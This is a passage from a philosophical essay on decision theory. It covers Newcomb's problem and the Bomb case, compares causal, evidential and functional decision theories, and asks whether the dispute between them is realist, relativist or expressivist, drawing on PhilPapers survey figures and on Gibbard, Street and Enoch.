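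Greene says that this doesn't vindicate EDT, even though its followers also get rich in Newcomb's problem, because their success doesn't generalise. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Edith can see whether the million is there, so her choice no longer gives her any news about it, and she takes both boxes whatever she sees. The predictor expects this, so she averages only $11,000, the same as Carla. Someone whose theory required taking one box even after looking would average $990,000. She could ask Edith, "Why aren't you rich?", just as Edith asks Carla. EDT's followers also give up the pleasure of smoking in the lesion case without preventing any cancer, unless the tickle defence works.

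Greene varies theories because he thinks it would be odd if being rational held people back. Lack of ability, false beliefs and bad luck can prevent someone from reaching her goals. If we remove those differences, he suggests, the people who still tend to do best are the most rational. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he excludes cases that reward or punish people for the theory they use. We would learn no more about CDT from a demon who kills its followers than we would about a flu drug from poisoning the patients who take it. He counts Newcomb's problem as a legitimate test because the predictor rewards predicted one-boxing however the agent arrives at it.

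This motivation has some force, but a supporter of CDT can accept that rationality sometimes holds people back. Lewis tried to explain how, replying that the predictor reserved the million for irrational people. Greene himself says that varying acts is appropriate in some contexts, and we can't determine from the results of the experiments which context is the right one for judging rationality.

The programme may also fail to support FDT in Bomb. Greene's causal version starts each experiment at the point where the agent can adopt a theory, and counts only what adopting it causes. If the predictor made her forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it. Greene says an experiment that varied the forecast would then test whatever produced the agent, not the agent's rationality. So if Bomb's long-dead predictor made her forecast that early, this version doesn't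 recommend the left box. FDT does, because it counts what depends on a procedure's output, not what adopting the procedure causes. Greene doesn't dismiss FDT, because he thinks it might solve problems that other success-first theories face. But two people who both put success first could still disagree about whether to take the left box.

### Avoiding sure losses

Coherence might be a more neutral test than success. Nobody wants to follow a theory that leads her to choose one plan when another would have left her better off however things turned out. If only one theory avoided such sure losses, people could accept it without first agreeing on how to count winners.

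But whether someone suffers a sure loss depends on how we divide the possibilities into states. If we divide them by whether the opaque box is full or empty, Edith loses $1,000 for certain by taking one box. If we divide them by whether the predictor is right or wrong, Edith gets $1,000,000 or nothing, Carla gets $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither does better in both states. Greene notes that supporters of CDT allow dominance arguments when the states are causally independent of the acts, while supporters of EDT require the states to be evidentially independent of them. So we can't apply the test without first taking a side in the dispute it was supposed to settle.

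Avoiding sure losses also places few limits on what people believe or want. A man who is certain, against all the evidence, that every predictor will be wrong about what he will choose can have coherent preferences. He expects to get $1,001,000 when he takes both boxes.

Stronger consistency requirements rule out more. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond proved that an agent must maximize expected utility if she treats a choice the same way whether it comes up on its own or late in a longer decision tree, and if her preferences don't jump when probabilities change slightly. But his theorem covers how to evaluate gambles, not whether to calculate their probabilities as CDT, EDT or FDT does.

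Even for gambles, the result depends on accepting the demand. The woman with Buchak's risk function r(p) = p² values $1 million at 1 and $5 million at 2. Suppose she has an 89% chance of receiving $1 million outright. Otherwise, she must choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Beforehand, her two plans amount to the second pair of options in Allais's example. Planning to take the certain million is worth 1 and planning to gamble is worth 0.9901, so she plans to take the million. But if she has to choose, the million is still worth 1 and the gamble is now worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65, so she prefers to gamble.

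If she decides afresh whenever her preferences change, a trader may be able to make her pay at each stage and end up with a sure loss. If she picks the best overall plan in advance and sticks to it, no series of offers that she foresaw can leave her worse off in every case than refusing them all, but she sometimes has to act against her preferences at the time. Whether her attitude to risk is coherent therefore depends on how she treats her earlier plans, and on whether we require people to act on their present preferences.

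Each of the three decision theories violates a different attractive demand. It seems that nobody should pay to avoid free information, but Edith would pay up to $979,000 not to see inside the opaque box before choosing. It also seems that nobody should have to pay to restrict her own later choices, but Carla would pay to commit herself to one box before the forecast. Fiona does neither in Newcomb's problem, but she violates Guaranteed Payoffs in Bomb. People can use coherence to work out what they have to give up if they accept a particular combination of demands, but not to decide which demand to give up.

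### What could settle the standard?

Sometimes an agent's desires settle what she should compare. A designer who wants her system to earn as much as possible after a predictor has examined it has a reason to compare whole programs. But Fiona and Carla both want to live and to keep their $100, and those desires don't determine whether Fiona should compare acts now that she has seen the bomb or policies from before she saw it. If she also wanted to be the kind of agent who does well under prediction, that desire would settle the question, but only because it already contains a standard of success.

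Without such a desire, somebody who argues from success needs a norm about which comparison makes an act rational, so success alone doesn't refute step 3. A realist can respond that we do know such a norm, and Bomb is probably the realist's best example. Schwarz considers a blackmail case in which paying $1 would save the victim from ruin. FDT recommends refusing, because people disposed to refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks the victim would be insane not to pay, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. But people can know things they can't prove to an opponent, and it is hard to believe that burning to death to save $100 is irrational only relative to a standard. If we do know that it is irrational, we know it from thinking about the choice facing a person in front of the bomb, not from comparing how rich each theory's followers end up.

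## Philosophers who still disagree about the boxes: what is the dispute about?

In 2009 PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, asked 931 professional philosophers to choose between one box and two. The *Preliminary Survey results* show that 292 (31.4%) favored two boxes and 198 (21.3%) favored one. Of the other 441, 219 said they didn't know the issue well enough, 124 were undecided, 44 skipped the question and 19 found it too unclear to answer. Only 15 (1.6% of the total) said there was no fact of the matter.

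A relativist might have hoped for more, especially since 258 of the same people (27.7%) accepted or leaned towards moral anti-realism. Most of them evidently didn't apply the same doubts to Newcomb's problem, at least when answering this question. But the question was only "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", which doesn't mention rationality, so a relativist could have answered "two boxes" to report what she would do. PhilPapers' *The Survey questions* lists "There is no fact of the matter" as a separate option, so someone who leaned towards one box but doubted that there was a fact had to decide which to report. One respondent, whose answers PhilPapers published, leaned towards one box and added that "there may very well be no fact of the matter."

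PhilPapers repeated the survey in 2020. Its *Survey Results* reports that 39% of the 1,071 people who answered this question favoured two boxes and 31% favoured one. Both figures are higher than in 2009, but PhilPapers warns against comparing them. In 2020 it invited a broader group of philosophers, and its percentages left out the 714 who skipped the question or didn't know the problem. With the same kinds of answer left out, the 2009 figures become 44% for two boxes and 30% for one.

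Specialists are less divided. In 2020, 73% of decision theorists favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one, in a sample of only 48, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a blog post that breaks down the answers by field. A realist who accepts CDT can say that the people who know the arguments best have mostly reached the right answer. The post, whose author thinks the specialists are badly wrong, tentatively suggests that exposure to the culture of analytic philosophy makes people more likely to take both boxes. Or people who already find dominance reasoning compelling may be more likely to become decision theorists. The survey doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

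### Contradicting each other or reporting different standards?

Carla says that taking both boxes is rational, and Edith says that it isn't. According to the relativist, neither sentence is complete until we add a standard. If each means her own, Carla is saying that two-boxing is rational by the causal standard, Edith is saying that it isn't rational by the evidential standard, and both are right. They contradict each other no more than Ronnie and Bradley do when Ronnie says he likes dancing and Bradley says he doesn't. The disagreement objection to relativism is that Carla and Edith do seem to disagree, since Edith can naturally answer Carla with "No, that's false", and each offers arguments that she expects the other to take seriously.

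One reply is that Carla and Edith are mistaken about what they are saying, like people who argued about simultaneity before Einstein. But physicists who learn about frames of reference stop arguing. If the dispute about the boxes also came from overlooking a hidden standard, it should have ended when philosophers identified the standards. Yet Lewis knew exactly which conditional each side relied on, called the result a standoff, and still thought two-boxing was rational.

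A better reply is that Carla and Edith are arguing about which standard to use. Two people organising a school sports day may agree about everything chess players do and still argue about whether chess is a sport, because they have to decide whether to include it. Similarly, if Carla and Edith had to share a single turn at the boxes, they would have to agree on what to do, and calling an option rational would be a way of arguing for it.

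This reply gives Carla and Edith something to disagree about only when they have to make a decision together or want to influence each other. But philosophers who never expect to meet a predictor also disagree about whether a stranger in a thought experiment chose rationally. The relativist still has to explain what would count as a good argument for using one standard. She can appeal to what Carla and Edith want, but they want the same thing, so this doesn't favor either standard.

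### Gibbard on disagreement in plan

Allan Gibbard, who imagined the coherent Caligula, offers an account on which Carla and Edith disagree even though there is no normative fact for either to get wrong. In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), he proposed that someone who calls an act rational expresses her acceptance of norms that permit it. In *Thinking How to Live* (2003), he restated the idea in terms of plans.

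Daskal (2009), in *Plan-Based Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes*, sets out the later version. Gibbard starts with an artificial concept, "the thing to do", and stipulates how it works. If I conclude that drinking some water is now the thing to do, I thereby decide to drink it. If I conclude that it is the thing to do in someone else's situation, I form a plan to drink if I am in that situation. Gibbard hypothesises that our ordinary judgements about what people ought to do are of this kind. On this account, Carla's claim that two-boxing is rational expresses a plan to take both boxes if she faces the predictor.

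For such plans to conflict, Gibbard has to define a situation very broadly. Suppose I have a dry throat. Jeremy plans to drink if he is in my shoes, and Alice plans not to drink if she is. If Jeremy's plan is only for Jeremy in my shoes, and Alice's only for Alice in my shoes, they can each accept both plans. So Gibbard counts a person's identity as part of the situation. Jeremy and Alice must both plan for the case of *being me*, with my throat and my circumstances, and their plans for that case conflict.

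This explains why differences in taste don't amount to disagreements. Ronnie plans to go to the party, but he also plans to stay away if he is Bradley, because being Bradley includes hating to dance. Bradley has the same two plans. Carla and Edith do disagree, because people use their own decision theory, unlike their own tastes, when they plan for others. Being Edith includes being disposed to act on what her choices indicate, but Carla doesn't defer to that disposition as Ronnie defers to Bradley's dislike of dancing. She plans to take both boxes even if she is Edith, while Edith plans to take one even if she is Carla.

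Long before he wrote these books, Gibbard helped to found CDT with the philosopher William Harper in a 1978 paper, *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. Like Lewis, they held that the predictor rewards irrationality. On Gibbard's later view, someone who calls the one-boxers irrational expresses a plan to take both boxes, even in their place and even if it means ending up poorer than they do. So someone can argue for CDT with complete conviction and still be an expressivist about its correctness.

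It is fairly clear why one person can't accept both plans, but less clear why Carla should care that Edith accepts the other one. A defender of Gibbard can answer that people plan partly by thinking together. Carla listens to other people's reasons, and to the second thoughts she had last week, because they may lead her to a better plan. If she ignored Edith's plan merely because it was Edith's, she would lose most of the point of discussing what to do. This explains why they keep talking, but a realist will ask what makes one plan better than another if there is no fact about which plan is correct. Gibbard can say only that calling a plan better expresses a further plan, and much of the disagreement between expressivists and realists is about whether that is enough.

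### Can someone plan well and choose wrongly?

Expressivists also have to account for mixed verdicts. Suppose a reliable friend tells Carla that the notes in the transparent box are fake, so she leaves them behind, and they turn out to be real. We would say that she made the wrong choice but reasoned well. Daskal calls this an epistemic innocent mistake, and nobody disputes that such mistakes occur. (He also thinks that expressivists have successfully answered the objection about complex sentences that Garfinkel raised, so he puts his weight on this one instead.)

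Gibbard thought there could be innocent mistakes with no false belief behind them. In his example, Socrates is in prison and must either drink hemlock or escape from Athens. If they each thought about it under ideal conditions, Socrates would decide to drink, but his wife Xanthippe would decide that the thing to do in his position was to escape. Gibbard suggested that people should plan by finding someone they can trust and planning as that person would. When Xanthippe considers what to *do* if she is Socrates, she trusts her own ideal self and plans to escape. But when she considers what to *plan* if she is Socrates, it makes sense to trust the ideal Socrates, so she plans to plan to drink. She can therefore say that Socrates made the right plan but did the wrong thing by carrying it out.

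Carla might likewise say that Edith planned as well as anyone with her outlook could, but that one-boxing was still the wrong choice. Daskal argues that this combination is unstable, because any reason Xanthippe has to defer to the ideal Socrates about what to plan is also a reason to defer to him about what to do. She should therefore defer equally on both. If he is right, Carla must defer to Edith on both questions or on neither. Deferring on both means that she will plan to take one box if she is Edith, so their disagreement disappears. If she defers on neither, she can't call Edith's plan the right one for Edith to have made.

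Daskal thinks the best argument on Gibbard's side comes from the earlier book. In its example, a community of Greeks accepts a norm about how to live that tells the neighbouring Scythians to be warlike. The Greeks also accept a norm that people should adopt whichever norms survive discussion and reflection, and pacifist norms survive the Scythians' reflection. So the Greeks think the Scythians should accept norms that prescribe peace but should choose war. Decision theorists similarly say that Carla should install a one-boxing procedure although taking one box is irrational. But installing a procedure and taking a box are separate acts with different effects, whereas the Greeks' two norms apply to a single choice. Daskal argues that anyone really committed to the norm prescribing war ought to reject the advice to plan for peace.

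He then turns to people who are, by their nature, unable to make the correct decision. Here he thinks we do make a mixed judgement, partly endorsing what they do, and that Gibbard has no way to express it. He suspects the same is true of any expressivist who ties normative judgements closely to action. Agents like this are common in Newcomb's problem. If a program can only take one box, a two-boxer will say that it made the wrong choice but, in some sense, did nothing wrong.

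Gibbard's theory covers what to feel as well as what to do, so an expressivist could reply that the two-boxer plans to take both boxes if she is in the program's position, and plans not to blame the program for taking one. Daskal denies that Gibbard's earlier account of moral judgement, which dealt with such feelings, can solve the problem. But his objection concerns how we judge people who couldn't have done better. Even if he is right, it doesn't undermine Gibbard's explanation of why Carla and Edith, who can each follow the other's reasoning, disagree about what to do.

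### Programming languages and alchemy

Carla and Edith may be answering different questions without noticing. In *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, Peter Gerdes says that arguments about the best decision theory resemble arguments about the best programming language more than arguments about the chemical structure of benzene. Benzene has one structure whatever anybody wants to use it for, but a programmer can't say which language is best until she knows what she wants to write. Gerdes thinks that once we have chosen one of his eight readings of "better", there will be nothing left to debate, because the reading determines which theory is better.

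He also compares decision theories to mathematical models of computation, none of which is the true one. A commenter replied that computer scientists can prove some of these models more powerful than others. For instance, a Turing machine can check whether any string of brackets balances, however deeply nested, and a finite automaton can't. The commenter expected that some decision theories would likewise turn out better than others for agents able to use them. But computer scientists can rank their models because they agree to judge a model by which problems it can solve. A supporter of CDT doesn't agree that a decision theory should be judged by how much money its followers make from predictors.

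In the comments, Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, instead compared decision theory to chemistry. Before modern chemistry existed, metalworkers, cooks and alchemists all had their own ways of thinking about materials. Each was useful for some purposes, and it might have seemed that none could be best. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules, which gave people a far more accurate and useful way of thinking about materials. Taylor thinks decision theory has already made some discoveries of this kind, such as probability theory and the Nash equilibrium, and that more are likely.

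The comparison gives good reason not to conclude that there will never be a best theory just because there are many today. It gives less reason to expect that a discovery will show Carla or Edith to be right. Both women can use the advances Taylor lists, and those advances have not brought their dispute closer to being settled. Chemists also abandoned many of the alchemists' questions instead of answering them, such as which of earth, air, fire and water was the most basic. A better theory of agents might likewise lead people to stop asking whether CDT or EDT is correct, and a relativist could readily accept that outcome.

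Another commenter said that Taylor's comparison works only if the aim of decision theory is to build useful agents or make good predictions. Many people who discuss decision theory don't seem to have either aim. Some argue, for example, that EDT gives us reason to cooperate with beings elsewhere in the multiverse whom we can never affect. They think EDT tells them what they have reason to do, and aren't recommending it as a tool for some agreed purpose. Gerdes could be right that they are confused, but programmers arguing about languages don't usually talk like this.

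The American writer Luke Muehlhauser took a similar approach to the word "should" in *Pluralistic Moral Reductionism* (2011). When two people argue about whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it, one means vibrations in the air and the other means an experience. Muehlhauser thought that people also mean different things by "should". If a speaker can say what she means, we can often find out whether her claim is true. If she can't, examining how she thinks may help her work it out.

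Once the people arguing about the tree distinguish the two meanings, they have nothing left to decide. Carla and Edith can also distinguish a causal "should" from an evidential one, but an agent facing the boxes still has to choose how many to take. She can't act on both senses, and distinguishing them doesn't settle which one to act on.

### Attempts to reconcile the theories

If CDT and EDT never really conflicted, nobody would have to choose between them. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that causal beliefs are tied to the point of view of someone deciding what to do. Roughly, to think that A causes B is to think that doing A would make B more likely, from the point of view of an agent deciding whether to do A. In a 2012 paper, *Causation, Chance, and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, he suggested that CDT is related to EDT much as objective chance is related to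 a person's degree of belief. Just as people normally base their degrees of belief on what they know of the chances, agents normally base their decisions on what they know of the causes, and this causal knowledge summarises the evidence that matters to a decision.

This works well for the gum case. An agent who is choosing freely has no reason to treat her own decision as a sign of her genes, so from her point of view, chewing gum neither causes nor indicates abscesses. But suppose an agent facing the predictor has evidence connecting her choice with the money, and the connection still holds given everything she knows about herself as she deliberates. On Price's approach, she then can't easily maintain that her choice makes no causal difference, so she can take one box and describe this as following CDT.

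Carla will reply that calling the connection causal doesn't put a million dollars in the box. She can introduce another word for the kind of influence she has over a light switch but not over yesterday's forecast, and say that she cares about that kind. Price can answer that we have no grasp of this further kind of influence apart from our experience of making things more likely by acting. If he is right, CDT has lost its foundation. That would be an important result, but it would be a victory for one side, reached through an argument about causation, and Carla would still have a choice to make if she rejected the argument.

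Simon Huttegger's *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (2023) makes a more modest claim. It revives the tickle defence by treating deliberation as a gradual process. Suppose Edith starts out undecided. She works out which option looks better, becomes a little more inclined towards it, notices the change in herself, and calculates again. If the predictor based his forecast on the same inclinations she can observe, she learns more and more about the forecast before she acts, and her act provides less and less additional evidence about it. Under suitable conditions this additional evidence disappears, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

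The connection has to fade almost completely before EDT recommends taking both boxes. Let *a* be Edith's probability that the opaque box is full if she takes one box, and *b* her probability that it is full if she takes both. For EDT, one box is worth *a* × $1,000,000 and both are worth *b* × $1,000,000 + $1,000, so she takes both only if *a* − *b* is less than 0.001. In the original problem, *a* is 0.99 and *b* is 0.01, so self-knowledge would have to reduce the gap from 98 percentage points to less than 0.1. That may happen if the predictor relies on a questionnaire about her inclinations, but not if he is just as accurate about people who have examined themselves carefully, and we can stipulate that he is. In that case, Edith should still take one box according to EDT, and she and Carla disagree as before. Even when Edith also takes both boxes, her reasons differ from Carla's.

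### Being unsure which theory is correct

The 124 philosophers who told PhilPapers they were undecided might wonder how to choose if they faced a predictor. MacAskill proposed a method in *Smokers, Psychos, and Decision-Theoretic Uncertainty* (2016). The agent assigns each decision theory a probability of being correct. For each option, the agent multiplies the option's value under each theory by that theory's probability and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. The calculation resembles Nozick's decision value, but uses these probabilities in place of his weights.

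Suppose that a philosopher is 99% confident in CDT and 1% confident in EDT, and that a dollar of expected value counts equally under either theory. Weighted by her confidence, EDT's $979,000 in favour of one box outweighs CDT's $1,000 in favour of both, so she should take one box even though she is nearly certain that two-boxing is correct. This result depends on the assumption about dollars, since neither theory determines how its numbers compare with the other's. She also has to decide whether to calculate the total causally or evidentially, and she may be unsure about that too.

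Garfinkel pointed out that people who deny that there is a correct decision theory can't coherently be uncertain about which one it is. A relativist can be unsure what CDT recommends in a complicated case, or whether she would still follow it after more thought. But if she is certain that no theory is correct, she can't give EDT a 1% chance of being correct.

But she may not be certain of relativism. Suppose she gives it 90%, CDT 8% and EDT 2%. If relativism contributes nothing to the calculation, because on that view neither option is better, then EDT's $979,000 multiplied by 0.02 easily outweighs CDT's $1,000 multiplied by 0.08, and the small chance that there is a normative fact determines what she does. A relativist needn't accept this, because she doesn't think her choice stops mattering if there is no such fact. If she is disposed to act on what her acts cause, that disposition still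 favours taking both boxes, and she has been given no reason to count it as zero.

The expressivist can replace uncertainty about a fact with indecision about a plan. Someone who is 80% confident in CDT is mostly, but not wholly, committed to planning as it recommends. But MacAskill's method uses two numbers, one for how likely a theory is and another for how much is at stake if it is correct. A plan's firmness can replace the first number but not the second, and both are needed to distinguish a weak commitment to something very important from a strong commitment to something trivial. An expressivist could treat the stakes as part of the plan, so that an agent who partly accepts EDT partly accepts a plan to give up as much as $979,000 to take one box. The expressivist then needs a way to combine several partly accepted plans into one choice, and it isn't obvious that firmness of commitment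 should behave like a probability when they are combined.

### What each view can make of the dispute

Realists have the easiest time explaining how philosophers talk. On their view, Carla and Edith contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong, and the 124 undecided people don't yet know which. Realists have more trouble saying how anyone could find out. Mathematicians can fail to settle a question for decades, but they agree about what would count as a proof. One-boxers and two-boxers, as Lewis found, don't agree about what would decide between them. The realist has to hope that some argument can end the dispute, or accept that one side sees the truth and can't demonstrate it to the other.

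Error theorists also take Carla and Edith at their word. They think Carla is wrong to call two-boxing rational and Edith is wrong to call one-boxing rational, which explains the stalemate. But an error theorist facing the boxes herself still has to decide what to do, even though she doesn't believe either choice is rational. If she thinks it over, rejects the evidential reasoning and takes both boxes, she has done everything that Gibbard thinks people do when they conclude that two-boxing is rational. She can insist that "rational" means more than this, but then she disagrees with him only about language, which makes no difference to how she deliberates.

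Relativists can say the same about deliberation. They disagree with Gibbard about what to plan for other people. A relativist who thinks that Edith's evidential standard settles how many boxes Edith should take will plan to take one box if she is Edith and both if she is Carla. She treats the two decision theories as Ronnie treats a liking for dancing. But Carla plans to take both boxes even if she is Edith. So this relativist disagrees with Carla about what to do in Edith's position, and has taken a side in the dispute she meant only to describe. She can avoid this by making plans only for herself, but then she will have no advice to offer if Edith asks her how many boxes to take.

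## Rejecting induction: does the relativist's argument undermine itself?

Iris has read the predictor's record, which shows that 99 of the last 100 people who took only the opaque box found a million dollars in it. She concludes that the next one will find nothing. She reasons this way about everything. Every tiger anyone has met ate meat, so she expects the next one to eat grass. Most people use induction, which means they expect new cases to resemble past ones, but Iris expects the opposite.

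Telling her that her method has always failed doesn't help, because she agrees and takes this as a sign that it is about to work. So she can use her method to justify itself, as we can with induction. Hume argued that anyone who defends induction by its past success is already relying on induction, and he concluded that habit leads people to expect the future to resemble the past.

Iris is a problem for the relativist because step 1 of the argument says that people can establish descriptive facts by reasoning. Carla and Edith learned by induction that the predictor is reliable. If people are bound only by the norms they accept, Iris makes no mistake in rejecting what Carla and Edith learned. The relativist's own evidence, such as the long stalemate over the boxes, then gives people a reason to accept relativism only if they already accept suitable norms about evidence.

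### Three charges of self-defeat

The objection, as Garfinkel puts it in *Realism and Rationality*, is that if there are no facts about what we should do or think, it can't be a fact that we should think there are none. The relativist's view is milder, since she allows such claims to be true relative to norms that people accept. But she has to admit that whether someone should believe relativism also depends on the norms they accept. Critics might conclude from this that relativism is false, that nobody can justify it, or that nobody can sincerely assert it.

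It doesn't follow that relativism is false. "No norm of belief holds independently of what people accept" is a claim about norms of belief, not a norm itself, and it could be true even if nobody ought to believe it. It differs from "No sentence is true", which refutes itself because, if it were true, it would be a true sentence. The claim that every truth is relative would be harder to defend, but the four-step argument doesn't need it.

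The charge about justification is stronger. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes, Parfit says that we couldn't have decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, because our having those reasons would be a normative truth. So a relativist can't claim for her view the kind of justification that she says doesn't exist. Parfit concedes, though, that this may not refute the sceptic, since a sceptical argument might succeed even if it undermined itself. An auditor might use a firm's own ledgers to show that they are unreliable, and the firm couldn't reply that the ledgers must be accurate because his argument depends on them. Similarly, a sceptic can argue that the realist's own standards of reasoning lead to the conclusion that there are no such standards.

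Parfit also saw an advantage for realists. In *On What Matters*, he says that if there are normative truths, one of them is that we ought to believe in them. So realists might be believing what they ought to believe, while their opponents can't be. This is correct but isn't evidence for realism. Similarly, if a god commands belief, only believers obey, but that doesn't show that a god exists.

Paul Boghossian's *Fear of Knowledge* (2006) discusses relativism about justification, the view that evidence justifies a belief only relative to a system of principles about evidence. One of its examples is Cardinal Bellarmine, who took Scripture as evidence about the heavens and rejected Galileo's astronomy. Boghossian doesn't think the quick charge that relativism defeats itself is decisive, because relativism might be justified relative to principles that relativists and their opponents share. His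 main objection concerns the principles themselves. Suppose that "Galileo's observations justify his belief" is untrue until we add "relative to his system". Then the general principles that make up his system, such as "observation justifies belief", seem untrue for the same reason. It is hard to see why the relativist would judge beliefs by principles she considers untrue.

The relativist can reply that accepting a principle needn't involve believing that it is true. As Carroll's Tortoise showed, anyone who reasons needs a disposition to make inferences, and that disposition isn't a further belief. But if she says this, "justified relative to Bellarmine's system" describes how Bellarmine is disposed to reason. She can keep using her own standards, but she can judge them better than his only by those same standards.

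The remaining charge concerns assertion. The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that "It's raining, but I don't believe it" could be true, although nobody can sincerely assert it. If asserting something implies that one's listeners should believe it, "Relativism is true, but you have no reason to believe it" is odd in a similar way. Garfinkel grants that people who reject normative facts can make claims without implying that anyone should agree, but he thinks this leaves them very little to say. But a relativist can still tell Edith that the standards they both use support relativism, and this may be a plain fact about those standards. A commenter on Garfinkel's post compared such facts to the strength of surface gravity, which differs from planet to planet but isn't a matter of opinion.

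So the relativist can argue sincerely with Edith, but not with Iris. She gets into difficulty only if she adds that everyone has reason to accept relativism, whatever their standards. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* accuses Sharon Street of something like this. Street holds that an agent's reasons for action depend on her normative point of view, and also that this doctrine is true from every possible point of view. The paper argues that the second claim conflicts with Street's account of reasons for belief.

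### Relativism about action only

Many people who find relativism about action attractive would rather say that Iris is mistaken. They can hold that norms of belief bind everybody, while norms of action depend on what people want. This avoids the self-defeat objection, because the argument for relativism about action then rests on reasons for belief, which the view does not treat as relative.

It is difficult to justify treating action and belief differently. Terence Cuneo argues in *The Normative Web* (2007) that if there are no moral facts, there are no facts about what people should believe either. He thinks there are facts about what people should believe, so he concludes that there are moral facts. He supports the first claim with the kind of parity argument Garfinkel gave Wei Dai, applied to belief. A fact that required someone to believe something, whatever she wants, would be just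 as strange as one that required her to act, whatever she wants. People disagree about both kinds of requirement, and nobody can detect either with an instrument. Cuneo was defending morality, but the same reasoning defends norms of rational action.

The four-step argument is open to a parity objection. Iris and an ordinary tiger-watcher agree about every tiger anyone has observed, and neither makes a logical mistake, but they disagree about what to expect next. If agreement on the facts shows that reason doesn't favour Carla over Edith, it seems to show that reason doesn't favour the tiger-watcher over Iris.

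One important difference is that Iris and the tiger-watcher disagree about the next tiger as well as about how to reason, so one of them will turn out to be wrong when it eats. Carla and Edith can open all the boxes and count the money without discovering that either made a false prediction. This suggests that we could defend treating belief differently from action on the grounds that belief has an aim of its own, truth, and action doesn't. Someone who believes that it will rain has made a mistake if it stays dry, whatever she wants. An act has no similar built-in test, because people act for all sorts of ends.

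Street developed a version of this idea in *Evolution and the Normativity of Epistemic Reasons* (2009). Selim Berker's seminar handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the argument. In its example, Ben says that there is intelligent life on the moon. He grants that the absence of water and air there makes this unlikely, but he counts only considerations about what is amusing as reasons for belief. On the account that Street considers, Ben doesn't really believe what he says, because believing something partly consists in treating whatever one thinks bears on its truth as a reason for or against believing it. If so, everyone who has beliefs already accepts this norm, and we needn't suppose that it holds independently of what they accept.

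Berker objects that Ben could still reject the norm as a general principle. He might treat a respected philosopher's opinion as evidence about it, and so genuinely believe that it is false. Iris is a bigger problem for the defence. She cares about truth and treats whatever she thinks bears on it as a reason, but she thinks that a thousand meat-eating tigers are evidence of a grass-eating one. Aiming at truth doesn't determine how to reach it, just as wanting money doesn't determine whether to follow CDT or EDT.

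We also can't treat truth as one more goal and say that Iris chooses poor means to it. *Kornblith on Epistemic Normativity* describes some problems for views of that kind. A true belief about the size of a dust bunny has little or no value, but someone looking at the dust bunny can have a very strong reason to believe that it is small. Such views also imply that if believing a falsehood now would lead a person to believe more truths later, she would have a reason to believe it despite decisive evidence against it.

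So people who want to call Iris irrational, and not just wrong about tigers, seem to need a norm that binds her even though she doesn't accept it. They can still be relativists about action, but not on the ground that such norms are too strange to exist. Hampton made the same point about the instrumental principle. They would need a reason particular to action. One candidate is the disagreement over Newcomb's problem, since philosophers are divided over whether to take one box or both, while hardly anyone sides with Iris.

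### Does deliberating commit us to better answers?

David Enoch argues in *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011) that people can't avoid relying on normative truths, in belief or in action. In a passage that Garfinkel quotes at length, he imagines a law student who is losing interest in law and wonders whether to study philosophy instead. She asks herself how happy she would be in each career, how much a reasonably successful lawyer earns, how much weight to give her father's disappointment, and how strongly she wants to do philosophy. Even with answers to most or all of these questions, she still has to ask what it makes most sense to do. Enoch says that in asking this, she assumes some answers are better than others and is trying to discover the best one, not create it.

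We can stop deliberating about a particular choice, but Enoch suggests that we may be unable to give up deliberating altogether. He adds that if we can't give up a project, we are entitled to believe in whatever it requires. Physicists are entitled to believe in electrons because they can't explain their observations without them, and he thinks deliberation supports belief in normative truths in a comparable way.

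The usual reply is that something can be indispensable without being true. A lost hiker may be unable to keep walking unless she believes there is a way out of the forest, but her need for the belief isn't evidence that there is one. By contrast, the results of the experiments would be surprising if there were no electrons. People would presumably deliberate just as they do now if there were no normative truths. Garfinkel calls the dispute over Newcomb's problem normative but admits that this is no argument for realism, since the participants may be debating a question that has no answer.

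A relativist can also question how Enoch describes the student. Perhaps she is discovering which of the things she cares about matter most to her, which she may not know until she has imagined both careers in detail. This is plausible for someone choosing a career, but less so for someone facing the predictor. That person already knows that she wants money and what each choice would cause and indicate, so she seems to have no further desire to uncover. If she still feels that she is looking for the right answer, the relativist has to say either that the feeling is misleading or that she is finding out which way of reasoning she is willing to endorse.

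### Would evolved intuitions match the facts?

If there are independent facts about what is rational, people need some way of knowing them. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that realists can't explain how people could know them. Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value. Almost everyone thinks that they have a reason to do what would help them survive, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. A creature that held the opposite views would run off cliffs and attack its young. Street suggests that if we had evolved more like lions, males might often have felt that killing other males' offspring was called for, and our considered judgements would probably have reflected this.

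The realist has to say whether this influence had anything to do with the independent facts. If she says it didn't, then relying on our evolved judgements is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. We might arrive, but only by luck. Careful reflection doesn't help, because we can test a value judgement only against our other value judgements, which have the same origin.

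Suppose instead that selection favoured people who could grasp the facts about reasons. Parfit suggested that humans evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and thinks there is a better one. The judgement that you should help those who help you functions like the reflex that pulls your hand away from a hot surface. Both link a situation to a response that tended to leave more descendants. This explanation works whether or not the judgement is true. It also explains judgements that many people now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Noticing fires and predators clearly helped our ancestors survive, because these could injure or kill them, but irreducible facts about reasons could not.

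The same questions arise about intuitions on Newcomb's problem. Our ancestors usually did well by attending to what their acts would cause. Someone who avoided a harmless plant because sick people tended to eat it would have gone hungry. Selection might therefore have favoured Carla's habit of holding fixed whatever her act doesn't affect. But our ancestors also lived among people who were good at guessing what they would do. Someone whose face showed that she would break her promises would have found few partners, just as the hitchhiker who won't pay gets no lift. So selection might also have favoured a readiness to do things that no longer bring any benefit, which would make one-boxing attractive. Both stories are speculative, but neither depends on which decision theory is correct. The intuition that nobody should burn to death to save $100, which gave realists their best case, has an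 even more obvious evolutionary explanation.

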